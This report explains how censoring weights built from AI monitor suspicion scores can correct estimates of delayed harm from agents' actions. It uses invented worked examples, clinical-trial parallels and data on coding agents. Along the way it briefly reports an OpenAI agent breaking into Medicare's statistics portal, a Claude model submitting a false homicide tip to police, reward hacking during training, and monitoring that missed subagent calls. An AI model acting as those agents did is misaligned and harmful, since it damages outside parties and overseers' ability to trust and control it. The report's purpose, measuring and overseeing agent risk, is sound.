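# Correcting estimates of delayed AI harm with censoring weights based on monitor suspicion scores

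## Why reverted and abandoned actions distort estimates of delayed harm

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions by itself, such as editing code, running commands and filling in web forms. Some actions do damage at once, while others cause delayed harm, meaning damage that becomes visible only weeks or months later. Measuring how often an agent's actions cause delayed harm requires following them over time, but people undo many of the actions, or stop watching them, before a late effect could have shown up. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting is a statistical correction for such gaps. Medical statisticians developed it for patients who drop out of studies, and in principle it could use the scores that AI companies' monitoring systems give to their agents' behaviour.

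An incident from 2026 illustrates the delays. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email. The public learned of the breach on 24 September. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government also meant to investigate why its own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. OpenAI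 said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

In the other, smaller case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and claimed to have information about an unsolved murder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police didn't know about the submission until the company told them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October.

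An analyst who checked each action once, thirty days after it happened, would have recorded both as harmless. At sixty days, an analyst with access to OpenAI's internal records would have found the Medicare breach but still missed the false tip. In these two cases the act was over quickly but was discovered late. In other cases the damage itself takes time, as when a code change works well until the first day of heavy traffic. An early count of harms is too low in both kinds of case.

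The site's records show that the Philadelphia tip was marked as spam, and it never reached an investigator, so nobody will ever learn whether it would have misled a detective. Interventions like this routinely make it impossible to observe what an agent's action would have caused, and most of them are deliberate.

### Censoring and the survival curve

Statisticians call records like these time-to-event data. Follow-up starts when the agent acts, and for each action the analyst needs to know how long follow-up lasted and why it ended. If it ended because harm appeared, the time to harm is known. Otherwise the action is censored, meaning the analyst knows only that no harm had appeared by the time follow-up ended.

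Actions can be censored because they are reverted, abandoned or recent. An action is reverted when someone undoes it before its later effects are known, as when an engineer rolls back the agent's code change on day three. It is abandoned when observation ends while its effects may continue, for example because a team drops the project or switches off the monitoring. A recent action, such as a change the agent made last week, is censored because it has had little time to cause harm.

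It is tempting to count the censored actions as harmless, or else to throw them out. Counting them as harmless pushes the estimate down, because some of them would have caused harm later. Throwing them out wastes what they do tell us (an action that sat in place for fifty days without incident is evidence about the first fifty days). The standard remedy dates from 1958, when Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the estimator that carries their names. It estimates the survival curve, S(t), which here is the share of actions that have caused no visible harm by time t:

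Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), with the product running over every time tᵢ up to t at which harm appeared.

Here dᵢ is the number of actions whose harm appeared at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still in place, under observation and harmless just before tᵢ. Each factor is the estimated chance that an action's harm does not appear at tᵢ, given that it had not appeared earlier. The estimated share of actions that have caused harm by time t is 1 − Ŝ(t).

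In an invented example, an agent makes 100 changes, and one of them causes harm on day 10, so the first factor in the formula is 99/100. Between day 10 and day 30, engineers revert 49 of the remaining 99, leaving 50. On day 30 one of those 50 causes harm, so the second factor is 49/50. The product is 0.9702, which makes the estimated harm rate by day 30 just under 3%. Dividing the two harms by the original 100 changes would give 2%.

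The extra percentage point comes from the 49 reverted changes. Once they are excluded, each of the 50 remaining changes effectively counts as 99/50, or about two changes, itself and roughly one of the reverted ones. The Kaplan–Meier estimate therefore already applies a kind of weighting, which spreads the weight of the missing actions evenly over those that remain.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that censored actions had the same risk of later harm as the actions still being followed. This is often reasonable when follow-up stops because the study reached its closing date, since the date is unrelated to how dangerous a particular change was. The assumption needs justification when people choose which actions to revert or abandon. If censoring is more common among actions with higher or lower risk of harm, it is called informative censoring, and it biases the estimate no matter how many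 actions the analyst collects.

### Reversion that follows suspicion

AI companies have built systems to find the actions most worth undoing. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the agents that work inside the companies. A monitor, usually another AI model, goes through a transcript of what an agent did and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. This process is "offline", meaning that it all happens after the agent has acted, so it cannot stop a bad change from going in, but it can prompt somebody to reverse the change.

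A flag is commonly based on a suspicion score. In a typical research design, the monitor receives the agent's tool calls (its commands to other software) and their results, and returns a score from, say, 1 to 5 for how likely it is that the agent was doing something harmful or unauthorised. The score does not have to decide the outcome alone, because filters and human reviewers come between it and any reversion. GovAI note that later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor had flagged.

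Suppose an agent makes 1,000 code changes, and the monitor gives 800 of them a low suspicion score and 200 a high one. If every change stayed in place for sixty days, 10 of the low-scoring changes and 40 of the high-scoring ones would cause harm, for a true rate of 5%. But in the first week, before any harm has appeared, engineers act on the scores and revert 10% of the low-scoring changes and 80% of the high-scoring ones. Within each score group, the changes they keep would cause harm at the same rate as the ones they revert.

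| Suspicion score (all numbers invented) | Changes made | Reverted in week one | Left in place | Harms seen by day 60 | Harms if all had stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 80 | 720 | 9 | 10 |
| High | 200 | 160 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 760 | 17 | 50 |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 17 harms out of 760, or 2.2%, less than half the true rate. It gives the 760 remaining changes equal weight in representing the 240 missing ones. Most of the remaining changes have low suspicion scores and most of the missing ones had high scores, so the remaining changes are much too safe to represent the missing ones.

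This bias arises only if suspicion influences what people revert and is also correlated with real risk. If the monitor's scores were noise and both groups carried the same 5% risk, the same pattern of reversion would leave 38 harms among 760 changes, which is still 5%, so there would be no bias. The better the monitor is at picking out changes that would later do damage, and the more faithfully engineers follow it, the more the uncorrected estimate understates the agent's risk. A company with good monitoring and quick rollbacks would see very few delayed harms in its logs, and could not tell from that alone whether its agent rarely made harmful changes or its engineers reverted them in time.

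It is hard to say how strong these links are at real companies. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI point out that this tells us little if employees catch only the obvious cases. They conclude that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring from what the companies have published. The published figures also concern whether monitors notice bad behaviour in a transcript, not whether a high score is associated with damage two months later.

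It is easier to document that companies cut short what looks bad. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on one of its models in February. Staff had noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task. The model was writing notes to an imagined reviewer in its code comments. This was a training run and not an agent's action, but the selection works the same way. Anthropic discarded the part of the run that looked worst, and nobody knows what the model would have become if that training had continued.

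Abandonment can push the estimate in the other direction, because teams abandon prototypes more readily than payment systems. If most of the abandoned changes were in throwaway code that was unlikely to cause harm, the changes still under observation are riskier than average and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of harm is too high. Reversion and abandonment usually both occur, so the analyst cannot assume that the estimate is too high or that it is too low.

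Censored actions also differ from actions that nobody followed at all. A censored action has some follow-up, and the analyst knows when and usually why it ended. Anthropic say that before the summer of 2026 they generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from their evaluations, after the fact. *Embedded assessments*, in which outside evaluators work inside a company, have revealed more gaps of this sort. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed every call to subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts for parts of a task. Such actions have no suspicion score, and possibly no record of what became of them. A correction for censoring uses only actions that somebody began to follow, so it cannot account for the missing ones.

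### From survey weights to censoring weights

The correction starts from an idea in survey sampling. Suppose a survey interviews one in ten city households and one in two village households. A plain average of the answers would give villagers far too much weight. But the surveyors know the sampling rates, so they can count each city household as ten and each village household as two. In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson gave the general form of this method, which divides each observed value by the probability that its unit would be sampled. Units that were unlikely to be sampled count for more because each represents many similar units that were missed.

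The same arithmetic corrects the estimate in the example of the 1,000 code changes. A low-scoring change had a 90% chance of staying in place, so each survivor counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11 changes. A high-scoring change had a 20% chance, so each survivor counts as five. The 9 harms among low-scoring survivors then count as 10 and the 8 among high-scoring survivors count as 40, so the estimate returns to 5%. This weighting redistributes the missing changes among survivors with the same score, whereas Kaplan–Meier redistributes them equally among all survivors.

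Weighting also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few changes. The 40 high-scoring survivors now represent 200 changes, and their 8 harms account for four fifths of the estimated harm. One harm more or fewer among them moves the estimated rate by half a percentage point. A surveyor sets sampling rates in advance, but the analyst has to use the logs to estimate the chance that an engineer will leave a change alone.

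James Robins, a physician, did the most to extend this work from surveys to follow-up over time. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces his interest in the problem to clinicians' knowledge that patients who stopped coming to the clinic differed from the rest on important risk factors, such as heart and lung reserve. The large statistical literature of the 1970s and 1980s had concentrated on independent censoring, where dropping out is unrelated to risk.

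In 1986 Robins proposed thinking of censoring as another treatment, which a patient may or may not receive at each point in time. The goal is then to estimate what would have happened if no patient had ever been censored. For agents, each day an action exists, it is either left in place and watched or not, even if nobody consciously decides this. The target is the share of actions that would have caused visible harm by day 60 if every action had been left in place and watched every day. We can estimate this share from the data only if the logged history accounts for which actions were censored, so that actions with the same history have the same future risk whether or not they were removed.

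Robins's first method for such questions, the g-formula, required models of how the outcome and the measured risk factors develop over time, and he recognised that errors in those models could make the result unreliable. In 1992 he and Andrea Rotnitzky introduced a weighted method that requires a model of dropout instead. This looks like an advantage for AI agents, where reversions are common and delayed harms are hopefully rare. In the invented example, the analyst has 240 reversions to use in modelling reversion, but only 17 harms to use in modelling harm.

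Richardson and Rotnitzky write that the 1992 estimators met with "both surprise and suspicion". Statisticians widely believed that in a randomised trial one should never adjust for anything measured after the start that the treatment might have affected, and the new weights were based on such measurements. The measurements were used to estimate who was likely to drop out, while the comparison between the two arms of the trial stayed the same. The weighting method was built for information that arrives after the start. Suspicion scores arrive this way, because an offline monitor produces them once the agent has acted, and sometimes again as more of the session comes in.

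Each part of the proposal has been used before. Survey weights go back to the 1950s and censoring weights to the early 1990s, and the leading AI companies already run monitors over their agents' work. But no published study seems to have used an AI monitor's suspicion scores to build censoring weights and estimate delayed harm. GovAI recommends that companies report the time lag between an attack and its detection, which would help an analyst decide how long to follow each action. To build the weights, the analyst would also need each action's suspicion score, the date of any reversion or loss of observation, and the date of any harm.

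## Deciding what a reverted or abandoned action should count as

A company that asks how often its agent causes delayed harm may mean the agent alone or the agent together with the people who check its work. If those people are good at their job, the two rates will be far apart. The analyst has to choose between them before computing any weights, because a reverted action is a gap in the data for the first rate and a complete record that ends without harm for the second.

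Take another 1,000 invented actions, again 800 with low suspicion scores and 200 with high ones. If every action stayed in place for 60 days, 2.5% of the low-scoring actions and 20% of the high-scoring ones would cause visible harm. On day one, before any harm has appeared, engineers revert 10% of the low-scoring actions and 75% of the high-scoring ones, chosen at random within each group. They leave the rest in place and watch them until day 60.

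| Suspicion score (all numbers invented) | Actions | Harms by day 60 if all had stayed | Reverted on day one | Left in place | Harms seen by day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 20 | 80 | 720 | 18 |
| High | 200 | 40 | 150 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 230 | 770 | 28 |

If the engineers had reverted nothing, 60 of the 1,000 actions would have caused harm. This *risk without reversion* is 6.0%, and it describes the agent and the work people gave it. The engineers prevented 32 of those harms and the other 28 occurred, so the *risk under oversight* is 2.8%, which describes the agent and its overseers together.

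One can also count a reversion itself as a failure, on the grounds that work somebody has to undo is bad work. The *composite risk* is then the share of actions that ended in harm or reversion, which is 258 out of 1,000, or 25.8%.

Dropping the reverted actions gives 28 out of 770, or 3.6%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the same here. That figure is accurate for the actions that survived review, and it might help someone decide how far to trust a change that has already passed. But the engineers chose which actions survived, so 3.6% is neither the agent's own risk nor the risk the company ran. It happens to lie between the two, which makes it look like a sensible compromise.

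The risk without reversion matters most when oversight is about to change, such as when a company plans to let the agent run overnight with nobody on call, or to sell it to customers who have no monitor. The 2.8% is of little use for those decisions. It is the figure to use when a company is deciding whether its present arrangement is tolerable, because it covers the harms the company will have to deal with.

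Now suppose the engineers become stricter and revert all 200 high-scoring actions. Harms fall to 18 and the risk under oversight falls to 1.8%. The composite risk rises to 29.8%, because there are 50 more reversions and only 10 fewer harms. Dropping the reverted actions now gives 18 out of 720, or 2.5%, so the agent seems to have improved. The risk without reversion correctly stays at 6.0%, because the agent and its work haven't changed.

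### The same choice in clinical trials

Drug regulators have faced a similar problem, because patients in trials stop taking the drug, add another one or die of something unrelated. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the American text of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation. It calls such occurrences intercurrent events, and it calls the exact quantity that a trial sets out to estimate the estimand. Under the guideline, trial planners should start from the objective, define the estimand and only then choose a method. They may have to revise an estimand that can't be estimated reliably, but they should not let a favourite method or the data at hand determine the question.

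The guideline lists several strategies for intercurrent events, and three of them match the quantities above. Under a hypothetical strategy, the analyst imagines that the event would not occur, which gives the risk without reversion. Under a treatment-policy strategy, the analyst uses the outcome whether or not the event occurred, which gives the risk under oversight, with the engineers as part of the treatment. Under a composite strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome, as when a trial counts patients who quit because of toxicity as treatment failures.

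| Quantity | Invented example | What it judges | E9(R1) strategy | How the analyst records a reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without reversion | 6.0% | The agent | Hypothetical | Censored |
| Risk under oversight | 2.8% | The agent plus its overseers | Treatment policy | No harm, if the reversion prevents it |
| Composite risk | 25.8% | How often work fails or does harm | Composite variable | Failure |

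The FDA warns that the treatment-policy strategy generally cannot handle terminal events such as death, because no later outcome exists to measure. A reversion isn't terminal in that sense, since the software keeps running without the change and somebody can still look for damage. If the company stops looking once it has reverted an action, it is using the guideline's "while on treatment" strategy instead, which counts only what happened before the event. The two strategies give the same result as long as reversion prevents the harm.

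A hypothetical scenario also needs to be specified precisely. The guideline's example is "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medicine is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. "If nobody had reverted the change" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean that the engineers were unable to revert the change or that they had no reason to. The risk without reversion assumes that they were unable to. A change they had no reason to revert would probably be safer, so an estimate based on that reading would understate the agent's risk.

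The analyst can treat some reversions differently from others. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, separate events that belong to the treatment under study from deviations that the analyst should treat as if they had not happened. They note that bodies deciding which medicines to pay for often want this, because patients in a trial may switch to drugs that ordinary patients would not get. For an AI agent, routine code review could count as part of the deployment, while a one-off security freeze in which staff roll back a whole week of changes could count as a deviation. The result would be the risk under normal review, which differs from both the 6.0% and the 2.8%.

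### When a reversion is censoring

The causal definitions come from work on competing events. A competing event makes the event of interest impossible: a man who has died of heart disease cannot later die of prostate cancer. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, distinguish the risk if one could somehow eliminate competing events from the risk with those events left to happen. To apply this to an agent's actions, let Y be 1 if harm appears by day 60 and R be 1 if somebody reverts the action by then. Write Y(r=0) for the value Y would take if nobody could revert the action. Then:

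risk without reversion = Pr[Y(r=0) = 1]

risk under oversight = Pr[Y = 1]

composite risk = Pr[Y = 1 or R = 1]

All three also assume that nobody stops watching before day 60.

Statisticians have long argued about whether a competing event is a form of censoring, and Young and colleagues answer that it depends on the estimand. An event is censoring if it leaves the outcome of interest unknown. When the log shows that an engineer fully reverted an action on day one, we know that Y is 0, so the reversion is not censoring for the risk under oversight. It is censoring for the risk without reversion, because we don't know Y(r=0). Loss of observation is censoring for both risks.

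This makes the risk under oversight much easier to estimate. In the example, the analyst only has to count the 28 observed harms, and the resulting 2.8% is correct even if an engineer reverted some changes on a hunch that appears in no log. Estimating the risk without reversion still requires the logged history to account for which actions people reverted, and the analyst cannot confirm from the data that it does. Censoring weights estimate the risk without reversion, so Xuan and colleagues match them to the hypothetical strategy. Weighting the 28 observed harms by score group, as before, brings the estimate back to 6.0%.

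The easier number, the risk under oversight, can mislead. Young and colleagues imagine a drug that instantly kills every patient by heart failure. Nobody who takes it dies of prostate cancer, so it appears to protect against that disease. Similarly, if an agent is so reckless that engineers revert everything it does on day one, its risk under oversight is zero. Young and colleagues recommend also reporting the risk of the competing event, which for an agent means giving the reversion rate next to the harm rate.

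Their real data also show how a composite can hide a difference. In a trial of high-dose oestrogen for prostate cancer, 26 of the 125 treated patients died of the cancer and 63 of other causes, compared with 35 and 54 of the 127 patients on placebo. Both groups had 89 deaths in total. Similarly, a cautious agent that causes few harms but annoys its users into reverting its work could have the same composite risk as a reckless agent whose users rarely check what it does.

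An analyst who assumes competing events are eliminated should also be able to say how anyone would eliminate them. Nobody can abolish death from other causes. Leaving an agent's change in place is easier to imagine, but not in every case. Young and colleagues discuss hospital-acquired infections, where discharge is a competing event. A hospital could delay some discharges, but it would never keep every recovered patient in bed. Similarly, no engineer would leave a change in place for sixty days if it stopped the payment system from starting.

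### Damage that a reversion does not prevent

Reversions are rarely as clean as the day-one rollbacks in the example, and sometimes the damage has already begun. Suppose an agent's change copies customer records to a public folder, an engineer reverts the change without noticing the copied records, and the leak is discovered on day 40. This reversion was not a competing event, because it did not make the harm impossible. To estimate the risk under oversight, the analyst should keep following reverted actions and count this one as a harm on day 40. If six of the 150 reverted high-scoring actions had led to harm in this way, 34 actions would have caused harm and the risk under oversight would be 3.4%.

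Also adding those six harms to the weighted estimate of the risk without reversion would count them twice, because the high-scoring actions that stayed in place already represent all 150 reverted ones, including any that had leaked something. The estimate would rise from 6.0% to 6.6%. The rule for ending follow-up can use only what people knew when they reverted the action. One workable rule is to sort actions in advance by whether undoing them could still prevent the harm in question. The analyst would stop following a faulty calculation once it is reverted, because reverting it can prevent later damage, but would keep following an email that a customer has already read, because recalling it prevents nothing.

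Engineers may also remove only part of a change. This hardly matters for the risk under oversight, since the analyst only records whether harm appeared. For the risk without reversion, the analyst must decide how much has to be removed before the agent's action no longer counts as in place. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) faced the same problem when tracking agent-written code in *Will It Survive?*. They knew of no established cut-off, so they defined a substantial change at four levels, from a quarter of the added lines to all of them. The number of lines changed is a crude measure of danger, because deleting the one line that disables a password check matters more than rewriting the ninety-nine lines around it. If parts of a change can cause harm independently, it is better to track each part as a separate action.

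When a team abandons an action, the analyst needs to know whether its effects continued. If the team shuts the service down, the agent's change can do no more damage through it, so the shutdown works like a reversion. If the team moves on while customers keep running the software, the change can still cause harm and only the monitoring has stopped. The FDA makes the same distinction in drug trials, where stopping the drug is an intercurrent event but leaving the study makes a patient's later data missing. A change that is still running but no longer monitored is therefore censored whichever quantity the analyst chose, and even an estimate of the risk under oversight then needs a correction.

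Logs may not separate these cases unless someone designs them to. The guideline recommends recording why data are missing, since a patient listed as lost to follow-up may have quit because the drug did not work. Similarly, a project listed as dropped may have ended because the agent's changes kept breaking it.

Changes that engineers would have reverted anyway once harm appeared are harder to handle. Suppose that on day one an engineer reverts a change that would have begun to corrupt invoices on day 20. Had it stayed, someone would have seen the first bad invoices and removed it then. This later removal doesn't affect a count of actions that cause any visible harm, because the first bad invoices would already have appeared, but it greatly affects an estimate of total cost, since no company would let the corruption run until day 60. A cost estimate should therefore assume that engineers ignore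 suspicion but respond to visible damage.

The FDA is similarly wary of unrealistic scenarios. It accepts that it may be important to know how patients would have fared if an extra "rescue" medicine had been unavailable, but it is much more doubtful about asking how patients who stopped treatment after a bad reaction would have fared if they had continued.

When harm prompts a reversion, both may carry the same date. Young and colleagues assume that within each interval people drop out first, competing events come next, and the event of interest comes last. This is a reasonable convention for their monthly trial data. But an analyst who applied it to daily logs would count a change that did damage in the morning and was reverted at noon as a reversion without harm. The analysis would therefore leave out the harms that people noticed fastest.

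### How often people undo or change agents' work

Public data on coding agents give some idea of how common these events are. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit, which records a change in the project's history. Users deleted 29.8% of it before committing. Excluding code that the agents themselves overwrote, users kept 65.4%. (An earlier release of the dataset put the share reaching a commit at 44%, and later papers still quote that figure.) In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of its output reached a commit. Baumann and colleagues caution that this higher rate may reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

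Whether this discarded code counts as reverted depends on when follow-up begins. If follow-up begins when the agent writes a line, about four in ten lines drop out before they become part of the project's history. If it begins when the project accepts the change, those lines never enter the data. The later start makes sense for most code changes, because code that nobody commits has little opportunity to cause delayed harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to commands the agent runs, which can take effect immediately. The definition of the quantity should state the starting point as well as the sixty days.

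Interruptions are less common. In SWE-chat, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of its turns (the work that follows one user message), depending on how much of the code the agent was writing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Fear of later damage is not among the common reasons listed. An interruption stops work without necessarily undoing any of it, so an analyst should not log it as a reversion.

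Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimates that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data. If an action is truly irreversible, reversion can't lower its risk, so the risk without reversion equals the risk under oversight. The choice between these two risks matters for the other 99%, though some of those actions will also have effects that nobody can undo.

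In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for damage directly. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, more than a quarter of them from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 90.50% of the episodes, only effort or trust was lost. Another 8.44% involved easily reversible damage to the system, and 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. Five of these affected something outside the project. The severity labels are rough, since the model's labels matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

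These figures are weak evidence about delayed harm because the logs end when the session ends. In 90.67% of the episodes, Tang and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had resolved the problem. Developers who undid the agent's work without saying so do not appear in the figures. The 0.07% is a share of complaints, not actions, and covers only damage that was visible while the developer was still talking to the agent.

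Other researchers track agents' code for months after a project accepts it, using survival analysis in which the event is a line being changed or deleted. In a study of delayed harm, that event is censoring, because it ends the period in which the agent's original line could have done damage. A line that survives for a long time isn't necessarily safe, since a dangerous line can also survive if nobody notices it.

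Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests (sets of proposed changes that a project has accepted) for at least five months. With each pull request weighted equally, later commits changed or deleted 34.5% of lines written by humans, 24.1% of lines from agents that work under a developer's supervision, such as GitHub Copilot, and 38.0% of lines from Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous software engineer. Half of the modified lines had changed within about 40 days, so a sixty-day study of delayed harm would lose a fair number of actions to ordinary editing. The researchers stress that a modification does not imply a defect. Of the commits that modified agent code, 35.6% fixed bugs and 38.3% made improvements or added features.

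Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, come closer to measuring harm by separating the reasons for a change. Across 182 code repositories, agents' lines disappeared at about the same overall rate as human ones, but their rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was 46% higher. They treat the reasons as competing events, because a line removed in a redesign can no longer be removed in a bug fix. Corrective changes are still an imperfect measure of harm, because an engineer may fix a bug after it has cost customers money or before it has affected anyone, and only the first case is a delayed harm.

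Xia and Miller also find that agents' code needed roughly 6% more maintenance for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's changes merged without review. This is a correlation, but it is a reason not to apply a risk estimated under one team's oversight to another team.

Published studies differ on whether agents' code lasts longer than human code, about as long, or not as long. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much of this variation comes from researchers' choices of method. They ran 88 versions of the analysis (a specification curve) on 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves and whether to count lines or whole pull requests. For supervised agents, mostly Copilot, these choices changed the size of the difference from human code but almost never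 its direction.

The result for Devin depended on these choices. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis had Devin's code changing sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. Only 3 did when the calculation allowed for correlation between lines in the same repository, which was no more than with shuffled labels. A company that counts its own reversions will face the same issue. An engineer who rolls back 200 lines in one commit has made one decision, and a model of reversion that counts it as 200 will give estimates that seem far more certain than they should.

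## Recording scores and modelling reversion and abandonment

In the invented examples so far, an action's chance of staying in place depended only on whether its score was high or low, and a table gave that chance. In practice, scores change while an action is in place, engineers respond to more than the score, and reversions are spread over weeks. The analyst has to estimate the chance of staying from a record of what people knew and did at each stage, so the first step is to build that record.

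### One row per action per interval

The usual format has one row for each action in each interval, such as a day or a week, until follow-up of that action ends. These rows describe three invented actions.

| Action | Week | Score before the week | Monitor version | Alert threshold | Who saw an alert | Task type | Reverted | Abandoned | Study ended | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
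| A | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 4 | Nobody | Billing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 4 | On-call engineer | Billing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 4 | Nobody | Prototype | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 4 | Nobody | Prototype | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 4 | Nobody | Billing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 3 | Project owner | Billing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An engineer reverted action A in its second week, after its score rose from 2 to 4 and set off an alert. Action B's team abandoned the prototype, and action C caused harm. A real table would include session features besides task type, such as permissions, size of change, user experience and the agent's model version.

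The threshold and the person who saw the alert need their own columns because engineers may never see the score. The system sends an alert when the score reaches the threshold, and a later filter may discard that alert before engineers see it. Action C scored 3 in both weeks but set off an alert only in the second, after the company lowered the threshold.

The four flags on the right are separate because a reversion counts as censoring only when estimating the risk without reversion. The table should keep recording harm after a reversion, since the risk under oversight includes that harm.

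Censoring caused by the end of the study can also be informative. In *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models*, Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues (2026) analysed 686 women from a German breast cancer trial that randomly assigned premenopausal women to hormone treatment only until December 1986. Follow-up ended at the same time for everyone, so premenopausal women who enrolled later had shorter follow-up and no hormone treatment. Among premenopausal women, those on the treatment left follow-up at about half the rate of the others, and recurrence also differed between the two groups. The same problem would arise if a company upgraded its agent halfway through a study, because the newest version's actions would have the shortest follow-up. The analyst can include the agent's version in the model, or include only actions that are at least sixty days old when the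 study closes.

The closest published parallel to this table comes from health records. In *Evaluation of adaptive treatment strategies in an observational study*, Kreif, Sofrygin and colleagues (2018) studied when doctors should intensify treatment for type 2 diabetes in response to a blood-sugar test. Their data covered 51,179 patients, with one row per patient for every 90 days. Doctors did not order the test in every period, so when there was no new result, the researchers carried the last one forward and added a column for its age. They argue that this is often enough, because a doctor cannot respond to a blood-sugar level that nobody has measured. They also recorded how often each patient had been tested, since patients who see a doctor often may differ in health from those who rarely do.

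A monitor may similarly rescore some actions often and others rarely, so the table should include each score's age and how often the monitor has updated it. In the diabetes study, adding the testing history hardly changed the results, but it cut the number of weights above 40 from 28 to 13 (out of 651,250) and made some estimates slightly more precise.

### Using the score from before the decision

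The score in each row must use only information from before that row begins. This is easy to get wrong, because companies rescore old sessions when they investigate an incident or test a new monitor, and the new score may overwrite the old one.

In the invented example of 1,000 actions, the risk without reversion was 6.0%. Engineers reverted 230 of the actions, and 28 of the other 770 caused harm. If the company later reruns its monitor on the full records, which now include the engineers' rollback messages, the monitor might give the top score of 5 to every reverted action and to no others. Every surviving action would then get a weight of 1, because no action with a score below 5 was reverted. No surviving action would have a score of 5, so none could represent the reverted ones, and the estimate would fall back to the uncorrected 3.6%.

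Rescoring after harm has appeared can raise the estimate instead. If the monitor reads the incident reports and moves the 18 harmful low-scoring actions into the high-scoring group, that group then has 218 actions. Only 68 of them stayed in place, so each of those 68 counts as about 3.2 actions. The group also contains all 28 harms, which therefore count as about 90, and the estimate rises to 9.0%.

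The safest practice is to store every score with the time the monitor produced it and never overwrite one. The interval each row covers also has to be short enough for scores to come before decisions. If the monitor scores an action on Monday and an engineer reverts it on Tuesday, a weekly row has no earlier score to use. Daily rows for the first week or two and weekly rows afterwards would handle most such cases.

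Upgrading the monitor causes a different problem, because the same score may no longer indicate the same risk. For example, the old monitor gave a score of 4 to 100 actions, 20 of which would cause harm if left alone. Engineers kept half of the 100 and saw 10 harms. The new monitor gives 4s more freely, so only 5 of the 100 actions it scores 4 would cause harm, and engineers have become less cautious about them. They keep 80 and see 4 harms. If the analyst uses a separate retention probability for each version, the estimated total is 10 × 2 + 4 × 1.25 = 25 harms, which is correct. If the analyst pools the versions, the retention probability is 130/200, so each observed harm counts as 1.54 and the estimate is only 21.5.

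The model therefore needs to let the effect of the score differ between monitor versions. The analyst could also run the new monitor over old sessions, using only the information available at the time. Those scores may predict harm better, but they belong in a separate column because engineers were responding to the original scores.

### From weekly chances to a weight

Each row in which an action was still in place and under observation gives one answer to the question of whether it left during that interval. The standard way to analyse these answers is pooled logistic regression, which *Estimation of time-varying treatment effects using marginal structural models* (2024) describes as the typical choice for weights of this kind. It treats all the rows as one dataset and fits an equation for p, the chance of leaving in that interval:

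log(p / (1 − p)) = a(week) + b × score + c × session features

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of leaving. The term a(week) lets the chance of leaving rise or fall with the action's age, because engineers may revert many changes in the first week and few in the tenth. Fitting the regression finds the values of a, b and c that make the predicted chances best match the outcomes in the rows.

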